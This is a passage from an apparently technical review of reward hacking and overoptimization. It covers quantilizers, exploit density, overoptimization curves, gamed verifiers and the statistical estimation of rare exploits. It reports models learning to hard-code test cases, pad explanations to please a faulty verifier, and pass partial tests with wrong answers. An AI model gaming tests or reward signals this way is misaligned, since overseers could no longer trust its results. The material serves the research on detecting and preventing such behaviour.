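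These exploits were ordinary bugs, each tied to its own task. The largest group had 55 programs, all different, with no sign of deliberate cheating. Rewarding one such program teaches the model little that would earn a reward on another task, whereas a lone curly bracket or a lenient test function can work on any prompt. Deng and colleagues saw the same contrast within their hard-coding loophole. Among programs that passed only the visible examples, honest but faulty attempts were common at first and clear hard-coding was rare, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

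Summing the densities of many unrelated bugs therefore overstates what reinforcement learning can amplify. A rarer trick that works across tasks is more dangerous, but models differ in how readily they transfer such a trick between tasks. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit produced less hacking than expected. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking from one problem to another. In their fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. Qwen 3 models did learn to hack in the runs by Deng and colleagues, where a single loophole was available on every problem.

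## Tasks with many steps and the question of what to count

Exploit density is the share of options that are exploits, and in a task with many steps the designer has to choose what counts as an option. The designer could count single actions, the plans those actions make up, the end states the plans lead to, or the strategies that many plans may share. Exploits can be rare by one of these counts and common by another.

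In the running example, good solutions outnumber exploits 100 to 1 among the draws that pass. Suppose all the good programs follow one of two designs, while all the exploits use a single trick. Counting strategies instead of draws then gives a ratio of only 2 to 1, and a system that chose each strategy with equal probability would return an exploit a third of the time.

### Actions and states

In the earlier example by Everitt and colleagues, grouping the options instead makes selection safer. One action leads to a good state, and all the others lead to the same corrupt state. The good state's observed and true rewards are both just below 1, while the corrupt state has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

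Two common ways of adding randomness to an agent fail here. A *softmax* agent takes each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value. The good action has the lowest estimated value, so if there are 100 actions, the agent takes it less than 1% of the time. An *epsilon-greedy* agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, apart from an occasional random move. If 10% of its moves are random, it reaches the good state on one move in 1,000. A quantilizer that chooses between the two states reaches the good one half the time, if its threshold admits both.

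The group's gridworld experiments also included a softmax agent. Its average true reward was between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on the number of good tiles, although even an empty tile was worth 0.1.

Choosing at random among high-reward policies can fail in the same way. If many routes lead to and from one corrupt state, many different policies collect a high reward there. A random choice among them mostly affects which route the agent takes to the same false reward.

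The number of states also depends on how the designer defines a state. If a state included the agent's last action, the example would have 99 corrupt states and one good one, and the quantilizer would do no better than an agent acting at random.

### Counting the states that supply the reward

The simple quantilizing agent picks a state and stays there, which is rarely possible outside toy problems. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general agent that chooses among policies but counts the states from which each policy gets its reward. They assume that every policy settles into a long-run pattern that does not depend on where it started. The *value contribution* of a state to a policy is then

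share of time the policy spends in the state × observed reward of the state.

A set of states is *δ-value supporting* for a policy if every state in the set contributes at least δ divided by the size of the set. Suppose a policy cycles through four states, two with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. Each rewarding state contributes 1/4 × 1 = 1/4, so the set of those two states is δ-value supporting for δ = 1/2.

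The general agent works as follows:

1. It estimates the value of every policy and finds which states support it.
2. It chooses sets of states that do not overlap, each supporting one policy, so that together they cover as many states as possible.
3. It picks a state at random from all those covered.
4. It follows the policy that this state supports.

A hundred policies that depend on the same corrupt state can no longer crowd out the rest, because only one of the chosen sets can contain that state. A policy with many sources of reward is also more likely to be chosen than one with few, and its sources are very unlikely to all be corrupt.

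The bound on regret, the true reward lost per step, is

regret ≤ 1 − δ × (1 − number of corrupt states / number of covered states).

To prove the regret bound, Everitt and colleagues use the fact that a policy's true reward is at least δ times the uncorrupted share of its supporting set. The agent chooses each policy with probability proportional to the size of that set, so the average of these lower bounds depends only on the total number of corrupt states. With δ = 0.8 and 5 corrupt states among 100 covered ones, the regret is at most 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24.

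The bound is much weaker in many environments because an agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states. If every policy travels nine tenths of the time and earns nothing on the way, δ cannot exceed 0.1 and the bound is at least 0.9. A bound that high is uninformative, because no policy could earn more than 0.1 per step anyway.

Everitt and colleagues present the general agent for theoretical purposes only. The estimates in step 1 require extreme amounts of data and memory, and the search in step 2 is computationally very hard. Even a grid of 25 tiles with five possible moves has 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) policies that always make the same move on a given tile.

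### Selecting at every step

A designer who wants to avoid such a search could quantilize each step separately. At every step, the quantilizer divides the base probability of each action it keeps by q. The probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so for a plan of T steps that survives every cut,

likelihood ratio = (1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = q^(−T).

With q = 0.5 and ten steps, this is 1,024. A choice that looks mild at each step can therefore amount to strong optimization of the whole plan.

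The alternative is to draw complete plans and quantilize once. The table is for a designer who already knows the cut-offs and redraws until a draw passes.

| Method, for a plan of ten steps | Average number of steps drawn | Highest likelihood ratio of a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilize each step, q = 0.5 | 20 | 1,024 |
| Quantilize whole plans, q = 0.5 | 20 | 2 |
| Quantilize whole plans, q = 1/1,024 | 10,240 | 1,024 |

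Selecting step by step takes little computation because it discards bad beginnings before completing them, but the same compounding that saves computation also removes the protection. To hold the highest ratio at 20, the designer would have to keep the top 74% at each step over ten steps, or the top 97% over 100 steps.

MIRI notes that Taylor showed ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In one of Taylor's examples, a player names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games and receives that amount. The base distribution is uniform and q is 12.5%. Using a separate quantilizer for each game restricts both numbers to the range 0.875 to 1, which makes those pairs 64 times as probable as under the base distribution. A single quantilizer for both games draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which makes them 8 times as probable. If the separate quantilizers were relaxed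 until their pairs were also only 8 times as probable, they would earn 1.65 on average, slightly less than the 1.67 from the single quantilizer.

How much the compounding matters depends on the kind of harm. If each of ten steps has the probabilities of variant B and a 5% quantilizer chooses each step, the chance of at least one exploit rises from 1% to 18%. That is about an 18-fold increase, less than the factor of 20 allowed for a single choice. Taylor proved that the one-step limit of 1/q holds for the total expected cost whenever costs add up over the steps. If the harm instead requires a particular combination of ten choices, its probability can rise by a factor of up to 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion.

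Taylor also explained why it can be dangerous to assume that costs add up across choices. In Taylor's example, a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. Another computer records the choices as zeros and ones and, after a million minutes, runs them as a program. A system that spelled out a harmful program would at most double the probability of each choice, but it would make the whole sequence 2 to the power of a million times as probable as it is under the base distribution. Quantilizers that made each choice separately would be very unlikely to produce that sequence, but a limit on how much each choice's probability can increase does not rule it out.

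### Step-by-step search with language models

Developers of language models often select among partial answers because sampling complete ones takes a lot of compute. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) illustrates this with a monkey at a typewriter. A monkey with 26 keys needs about 260 attempts to type a given ten-letter word if a perfect checker inspects every letter, but about 140 trillion if the checker inspects only complete words.

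*Blockwise best-of-n* draws n continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats this until the answer is complete. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* explains that this effectively scores an exponentially large number of complete answers. In the experiments in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), the blockwise method reached similar rewards to ordinary best-of-n with far fewer candidates.

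The KL divergence of a complete answer is the sum of the average divergences at each step, so it grows in proportion to the number of selections. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives upper bounds for a method that chooses among candidate blocks of 16 tokens. The bound is 2.9 nats with two candidates per block and 27.7 nats with 16 candidates. Choosing once among 16 complete answers has a bound of 1.8 nats, and a single choice would need about 3 trillion answers to have a bound of 27.7 nats. The actual divergences may be well below these bounds.

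Stronger selection helps only while the scores of partial answers are reliable. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared best-of-n with beam search, which repeatedly extends the highest-scoring partial solutions. Beam search did better with small budgets but worse with large ones. On easier problems, it showed signs of overoptimization, which the paper attributes to spurious features in the verifier's scores. On problems of medium difficulty, it consistently outperformed best-of-n.

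Step-by-step search can also lose the correct answer permanently. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, call a partial solution viable if some correct solution begins with it. A search that keeps only one partial solution cannot recover once it picks one that is not viable. If each step had a 5% chance of this happening, 40% of searches would fail within 10 steps and 64% within 20. Assuming that random errors are independent and normally distributed, Joo and Klabjan show that the risk comes from the highest errors among the candidates. Keeping several partial solutions reduces the risk, because the search then fails only if several errors coincide.

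Their remedy changes what the search counts, favouring partial solutions that score well and differ from one another, so near-copies of one overrated idea cannot fill every place in the search. The method improved on ordinary step-by-step search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods tested in 14 of 16 settings.

### Limiting how often an agent visits each state

A designer can also put the limit on states, where small changes to each action may add up to a large effect. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, completed an analysis of this approach for environments with a finite number of states and known rules. The unknown harm is a penalty attached to each state, and its average under a trusted base policy is at most 1. An adversary who knows the agent's policy would put the whole penalty on the state whose frequency had risen most. The policy with the best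 guarantee therefore maximizes

average observed reward − η × highest likelihood ratio of any state,

where η is the weight of the penalty. The likelihood ratio compares how often the two policies visit a state, with later visits counting for less.

An agent cannot produce every possible distribution over states, because it must sometimes pass through one state to get to another. The solution is therefore no longer simply the top fraction of a ranking. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to be random, and it depends on where the agent starts. With standard discounting, it needs no memory of earlier states, and Kosoy proved that a computer can find it exactly in polynomial time.

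Limiting visits to states does not help if the base policy already spends most of its time in a corrupt state. In the example by Everitt and colleagues, an agent that chooses at random among 100 actions is in the corrupt state 99% of the time. If the base policy is to act at random, the method keeps the agent there at least as often. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by giving each state equal weight, however often random actions lead to it.

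In the trading example, the harm lies in the full record of trades, so a penalty on states covers it only if each possible record is a separate state. That requires more than 2^1,000,000 states, which makes an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states useless in practice.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a related result for the penalties used in training. Almost no penalty based only on differences in actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward in general, while a chi-squared penalty on occupancy gives the lower bound described earlier. They expect the choice between penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy to matter for language models that use tools or act over many turns of conversation. They also compared counting states alone with counting states together with actions. Under the chi-squared penalty, counting states alone raised true reward in the pandemic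 task from −11.17 to −10.68, but lowered it in the traffic task from −1.15 thousand to −2.18 thousand, only slightly above the base policy's −2.28 thousand.

### When isolated exploits can be detected

Everitt and colleagues' bounds depend on how many states are corrupt, but not on where they are. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) shows that the arrangement can matter more than the number. The paper assumes that the distance between states is known and that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than that distance. A corrupt state is *spiky* if its observed reward breaks this rule when compared with nearby states.

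Their algorithm measures how badly each state breaks the rule and sorts the states from worst to best. It goes down the list, removing each state that still conflicts with those remaining, and stops at the first one that does not. It finds exactly the corrupt states if each of them conflicts more with the uncorrupted states than any uncorrupted state does with all other states.

The agent then replaces each false reward with the lowest value consistent with the remaining states. If some optimal policy avoids every corrupt state, training on the corrected rewards leads to a truly optimal policy.

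Mancuso and colleagues tested this on two grids of 25 tiles. The best tile had a reward of 10, and corrupt tiles displayed 11. One grid had two corrupt tiles in the corners, and the other had these and two more on the way to the best tile. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent earned a true reward of 48 per episode on both grids, while the agent that detected corruption earned 64, the highest possible. The second agent needed about twice as many episodes as an agent trained on the true reward.

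A quantilizing agent that chose uniformly at random from the tiles displaying at least 10 would pick the good one only a third of the time on one grid and a fifth of the time on the other. The algorithm still detects the corruption because each false reward differs sharply from the rewards on neighbouring tiles. If the observed reward rose by 1 per tile towards a false peak of 11, no pair of neighbouring tiles would break the rule, and the algorithm could miss the corruption entirely.

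The designer must also define the distance. On a grid, the number of moves between tiles is a natural choice. A useful distance between computer programs is much harder to find, because changing a single character can break a working program.

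## What overoptimization curves reveal about exploits

An overoptimization curve plots true reward against the strength of optimization. Researchers make one by optimizing a proxy reward to different degrees and scoring the results by a standard they trust more. The curve shows where further optimization stops helping on average, but the part before that point contains very little information about rare exploits.

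### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first extensive measurement of such curves. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the score from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They had the gold model compare pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.

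The researchers then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the KL penalty to zero in most of the reinforcement learning runs. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The average gain in gold score over the initial model, in standard deviations, followed two formulas:

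best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, which is about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats, and it predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold at d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks.

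| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| d at which the gain is back to zero | α/β | exp(α/β) |

One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but this is the peak's location, not its height. Doubling β in the best-of-n formula halves the gain at the peak and cuts the KL divergence there to a quarter. In reinforcement learning, the divergence at the peak is more sensitive to these coefficients, dropping from about 55 nats to about 7 when α/β falls from 3 to 2.

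Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, and the coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes. More training data also raised the gold score, but the coefficients changed less regularly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model had little effect. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

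Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score to independent, normally distributed errors, which slow the rise of true reward but never reverse it. They attribute β mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to prefer longer answers may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. β is therefore more informative about exploits than α.

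### From the curve to the good-to-exploit ratio

Suppose a developer who uses best-of-n adds one more candidate. The result changes only if the new candidate outranks all the others, which has probability 1/(n + 1). The change in average true reward is therefore

(1/(n + 1)) × (average true reward of a new winner − average true reward of the winner it replaces).

The curve rises as long as the new winners are better on average than the ones they replace, and it peaks when the two are equally good.

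In variant B of the running example, an extra candidate helps when a good solution replaces a poor one, and it does damage when an exploit replaces a good solution. The first event has probability 0.1 times the current share of poor results. The second has probability 0.001 times the current share of good results. The two are equal when

good results / poor results = 0.1/0.001 = 100,

which is the ratio of good solutions to exploits in the base distribution. At n = 44, the best n, 94.8% of results are good and 0.9% are poor. A developer who knew that a task had this structure could read the ratio off the peak. With exploits ten times rarer, the curve would keep rising until good results outnumbered poor ones by about 1,000 to 1.

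The true reward curve can rise while the ratio of good results to exploits falls. In variant B, average true reward rises from 0.10 to 0.95 between n = 1 and n = 44, while the ratio drops from 100 to 1 to about 22 to 1. True reward rises because poor solutions become rarer faster than exploits become common.

Moya and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for training on a pass-or-fail test. Let p be the share of answers that the test accepts, and q the share of exploits among them. If the test accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). It falls when

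p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

For example, if the test accepts half of all answers and 10% of those are exploits, raising the acceptance rate by one percentage point raises correctness by 0.9 points. A 1.8-point rise in the exploits' share of accepted answers cancels this gain. In a simulation with a simple policy, correctness kept rising when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

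### Different densities, the same early curve

The next table shows average true reward under best-of-n for three versions of variant B. Good solutions make up 10% of the base distribution in each, and only the share of exploits differs.

| n | No exploits | Density 0.01% | Density 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.343 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.645 |
| 20 | 0.878 | 0.877 | 0.861 |
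| 100 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.000 |

Up to n = 10, the three curves are almost identical. At n = 20, a developer would need about 140,000 trials to distinguish a density of 0.01% from zero by two standard errors. The density is easy to estimate well past the peak, where true reward is close to (1 − density)ⁿ, but by then many of the results are exploits.

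Extending a fitted curve beyond the data can also mislead. A curve of the form d(α − βd) with the same starting point and peak as variant B predicts a true reward of 0.78 at n = 1,000, but the actual value is 0.37. The formula fails because all the exploits are clustered at the top of the ranking. The 2022 curves are averages over many prompts and kinds of error, so a good fit to them does not guarantee that the curve for another task will have the same shape.

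### What an average leaves out

An average over a test set can miss exploits that are very rare and very harmful. Suppose one solution in a million is an exploit that gets the highest score, and it does as much harm as 100,000 good solutions do good. Best-of-20 returns it on one task in 50,000, which lowers the expected true reward from 0.88 to about −1.1. A trial on 1,000 tasks would not include the exploit 98% of the time, and the measured average would then be close to 0.88.

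Scores on individual prompts also behave much less regularly than the average. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is full of holes but holds water. With 10 candidates, best-of-n selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates it selected a sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and with 30,000 a sentence about a pothole, which scored 0.55. The proxy scores for these three answers were 0.23, 0.90 and 0.95.

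A curve with a single peak can therefore average over tasks that need different settings. Suppose a developer's tasks resemble variant B, except that half have an exploit density of 1% and half have a density of 0.01%. The best n is 23 for the first half and 66 for the second, but the average curve peaks at 31. At that setting, exploits make up 27% of the results on the first half and 0.3% on the second.

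Using KL divergence as the horizontal axis also causes a problem when researchers compare methods. In the 2022 experiment, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve true reward and to overoptimize. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted true reward against proxy reward. They advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, for reasons like those in Wahi's example of three worthless outputs.

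In the running example, too, methods with the same divergence can differ in risk. At about 2.3 nats in variant B, exploits make up 1.0% of results from a quantilizer, 2.6% from ideal KL-regularized training and 4.3% from best-of-n. If the exploits scored 2.0 instead of 1.0, only the figure for KL-regularized training would change, to about 30%.

### How the peak depends on preference data

The 2022 experiment left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence in nats.

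In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each of the two budgets limits how many answers a policy can effectively choose among. A divergence of K nats allows it to pick the best of about eᴷ answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which only a fraction p is relevant to a given prompt. The best of m normal draws lies about σ√(2 ln m) above the average, so

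gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

For the divergence budget, the proof shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing over t gives a limit of σ√(2K). Since d = √K, this limit is linear in d, like the αd term in the 2022 formulas. Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a factor of about √2 of the limit when both budgets are large. Noisy labels do not change this result.

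The theory recommends increasing the divergence budget in line with ln(pM). Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy. They also reweighted the same answers exponentially to imitate the optimum of KL-regularized training.

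The table shows the share of the variation in peak height (R²) that each of four formulas explained in four of the ten settings. Each formula had two free coefficients.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
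| 4B | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is weaker. The difference was statistically significant for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, the fits were looser, at 0.947 to 0.963. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M).

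The new formula matches the 2022 forms on the initial rise but not after the peak. Once K exceeds ln(pM), the theoretical gain levels off instead of falling, because the theoretical proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons, so optimizing it more strongly never lowers true reward on average. A trained reward model has no such guarantee. The theory's only source of error is a lack of data, so the formula also leaves out the kind of systematic error that creates exploits. A good fit to peak heights therefore does not give an estimate of exploit density. The experiments tested how peak height depends on M but did not test the recommended divergence budget in policy training.

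### Direct alignment and generative judges

Later experiments reproduce the rise and fall more reliably than they reproduce the exact formulas. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied Direct Preference Optimization, IPO and SLiC, three methods that need no separate reward model. They trained three sizes of model to summarize Reddit posts, with seven penalty strengths, and used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the win rate often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

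The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the 2022 best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data do not favour either formula.

Model size mattered more than in 2022. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model did so much less, and hardly at all with IPO. The two results may be compatible, because under direct alignment the language model also serves as the reward model, so a larger model means a larger proxy. Penalizing length to address a known weakness of these methods did not prevent the decline.

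In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using language-model judges that gave their verdicts as text. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes. Some of the smaller judges reasoned first, and others answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, writers trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak gold rating. In another test, training with a reasoning judge that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than training with a later version that had 82.3%.

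This differs from the 2022 results, which gave weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons resist optimization equally well. It agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts whether models will exploit a judge. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found little or no relation between the implicit reward's accuracy and the trained model's quality among models of the same size.

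With a reasoning judge, larger writers also peaked earlier. The writer with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130, the one with 4 billion around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the 460 steps. In 2022, the two sizes of language model peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The results do not necessarily conflict, because a larger model might reach the same divergence in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues had records of the divergence only in smoothed form and did not fit a formula to it.

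Developers can also retrain the reward model on answers from the latest policy. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds would add βd × ln k to the final gain. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with a small language model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive, although the improvements shrank after the third.

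The predicted logarithm also implies shrinking improvements, but the experiment is not a clean test of this because the prediction assumes that α and β stay constant and that each round continues from the last. The most successful version kept all earlier preference data, which improved the proxy, and restarted from the original model each round. Wolf and colleagues also compared whole distributions of scores and found that the proxy and gold distributions moved apart again at high divergence, which the average scores did not fully show.

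### When the gold model shares the error

If the gold model also overrates an exploit, it scores the exploit as a good answer. In variant B, the measured true reward at n = 1,000 would then be 1.00 instead of 0.37, and the curve would have no peak. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out differences between the gold model and what people want. They also warn that reward models may make correlated errors, so results from an artificial setup may not carry over to human judgments.

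The story-writing experiment shows why this matters. The gold judge, the smaller judges and the writers all came from the same model family, Qwen3. In one setting, when the writer trained with a direct judge reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories had the same opening line. Raychev and colleagues then had another, larger judge compare stories from the two kinds of training. It preferred the stories from the direct judge's writer in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that part of the advantage the gold judge measured may come from preferences it shared with the other direct judges, since it also answered directly.

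### Curves for verifiable rewards

Running a program can check it more reliably than a learned verifier does. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares the two methods under best-of-n. With a verifier that executed the programs, true reward rose steadily to 0.831 at n = 2,048. With a learned verifier, true reward peaked near n = 512 and then fell to 0.104, although the proxy score kept rising.

The same paper tests whether fresh labels help. In each of ten rounds, the learned verifier picked the top 32 of 512 programs, and execution showed which of them worked. Retraining the verifier on these results raised the true reward of its selections from 0.154 to 0.306. Without retraining, true reward fell to 0.125.

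When a test checks only part of an answer, training against it can favor exploits over correct answers. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to rules, but their test checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct only at the end, so copying it passed the test. The model first learned from examples split equally between correct answers and exploits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the test accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

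The proxy's own curve cannot reveal such a failure. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record, including every answer, reward and gradient, would be identical if all the accepted answers were correct. Detecting exploits therefore requires information about correctness from outside the test. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a practical example, in which a model writes code in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The reward rose quickly, but the increase could have come from valid syntax, real solutions, or changes to the problem that the checks against cheating missed.

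*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) needs no gold model because it uses a task whose true reward a program can calculate exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks requests from an AI agent, and a language model must explain each decision by naming the features of the request that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out which features actually caused each decision. The true reward depends mainly on how well the model's answer matches those features.

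The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters against several faulty verifiers, starting from a true reward of 0.731. Training on the exact reward raised it to 0.871 on average. The faulty verifiers produced four different patterns:

- *Padding.* One verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to explain the decision. The model learned to name eight features where three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while true reward fell to 0.667.
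- *Saturation.* Another verifier checked only whether the answer stated the right decision. Almost every answer soon passed, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no signal, and true reward drifted to 0.714.
- *Dilution.* Random errors in reading the named features weakened the training signal.
- *No harm.* Some errors left the ranking of explanations mostly intact. With a verifier that could not tell certain related features apart, true reward still rose to 0.844 in one run and 0.806 in another.

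The 2022 formulas do not account for saturation, in which the curve flattens because there is no training signal left, even though the verifier is poor.

In ten further runs with different models, software and settings, the verifier that rewarded padding always led to a lower true reward than the exact verifier, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven of the runs. The size of the difference varied between setups, and five attempts to explain the variation, all planned in advance, did not produce a formula that held across setups.

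## Estimating exploit density in real tasks

An overoptimization curve reveals rare exploits only after optimization has gone too far, so a developer setting a safe limit in advance has to measure exploit density another way. Labelling random samples works for densities down to about one in ten thousand. Methods that push a model towards a particular exploit can estimate probabilities close to one in a billion, but only if someone can already define the exploit.

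### Labelling a random sample

The simplest method is to draw solutions from the base distribution, select those with a high proxy reward, and label them with a stronger check. The check might be a larger test suite, a more expensive judge or an expert. Stroebl and colleagues used the extended tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ this way. Solutions with a low proxy reward cannot be exploits, so they need no labels.

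If the density of exploits is p, the probability that N independent draws contain none is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. Observing N draws with no exploits therefore gives an upper bound of about 3/N on the density, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

A developer who plans to optimize strongly needs many draws to establish such a bound. In the worst case, exploits outrank everything else, as in variant B of the running example. To keep best-of-100 from returning an exploit more than 1% of the time, the density must then be below about 0.01%, and showing that takes 3/0.0001 = 30,000 draws with no exploits. For the same 1% limit, best-of-10 would need 3,000 draws and best-of-1,000 would need 300,000. In the running example, only about a tenth of draws score highly enough to need labels, so 30,000 draws require about 3,000 labels.

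A developer with few labels can find more exploits by choosing carefully what to label. The table shows what a developer would find with 300 labels in variant B, where the true density is 0.1%.

| Solutions labelled | Draws needed | Exploits expected | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 300 | 0.3 | 74% |
| Random draws scoring 0.9 or more | about 3,000 | 3 | 5% |
| Winners of best-of-100 | 30,000 | 29 | almost zero |

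If none of 300 best-of-100 winners is an exploit, the rule of three bounds the method's exploit rate at 3/300 = 1%. This test uses the same 30,000 draws as before but only a tenth of the labels, and it requires no assumption about how exploits rank. The result applies only to n = 100, whereas a bound on density gives a worst case for every n.

A single exploit in the sample raises the bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N, so the developer would need 47,000 draws instead of 30,000. Labeling errors also increase the number of draws needed. If the stronger check misses half of all exploits at random, a clean sample must be twice as large to support the same bound.

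### Fitting a model to a labelled pilot

Developers often have a few dozen labelled samples for each of many tasks. These are too few to measure each task separately, but a statistical model can combine them. Iyengar does this with SPLIT, a method for deciding how to spend a fixed computing budget on samples, models and verification. It works in four steps:

1. From the number of correct samples on each task, it fits a distribution of solve rates across tasks.
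2. From the verifier's verdicts, it estimates the true-accept rate and a distribution of false-positive rates. For language-model judges, it also estimates how often repeated calls make the same mistake.
3. For each pair of models, it estimates how strongly they tend to fail on the same tasks.
4. It predicts the success rate of every available configuration and picks the best.

The fitted distributions keep the estimates from depending too heavily on small counts. Suppose false-positive rates average 1% across tasks, and the fitted distribution carries as much weight as 50 extra samples. If the verifier accepted none of 32 wrong solutions to a task, the estimate for that task is 0.6% instead of zero, and if it accepted three, the estimate is 4.3% instead of 9.4%.

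Assuming that all tasks are alike can cause large errors. One model in Iyengar's data solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured solve rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Iyengar tested SPLIT on seven public benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and software engineering, usually calibrating it on half of the tasks and testing it on the rest. Its success rate was within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best configuration in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Always using the strongest model, for example, lost about 12 points on the mathematics problems, because small budgets were too small for even one of its samples.

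This gap, which Iyengar calls regret, measures how good a decision is, not how accurate an estimate is. On one set of programming problems, the largest forecasting error among 13 configurations averaged between 3.2 and 8.5 points, depending on the budget, while the regret was 0.2 to 1.2 points. Most of the error was shared by all configurations, so it did not affect their ranking. A developer who needs to know whether exploit density is 0.01% or 0.1% can't rely on the small regret.

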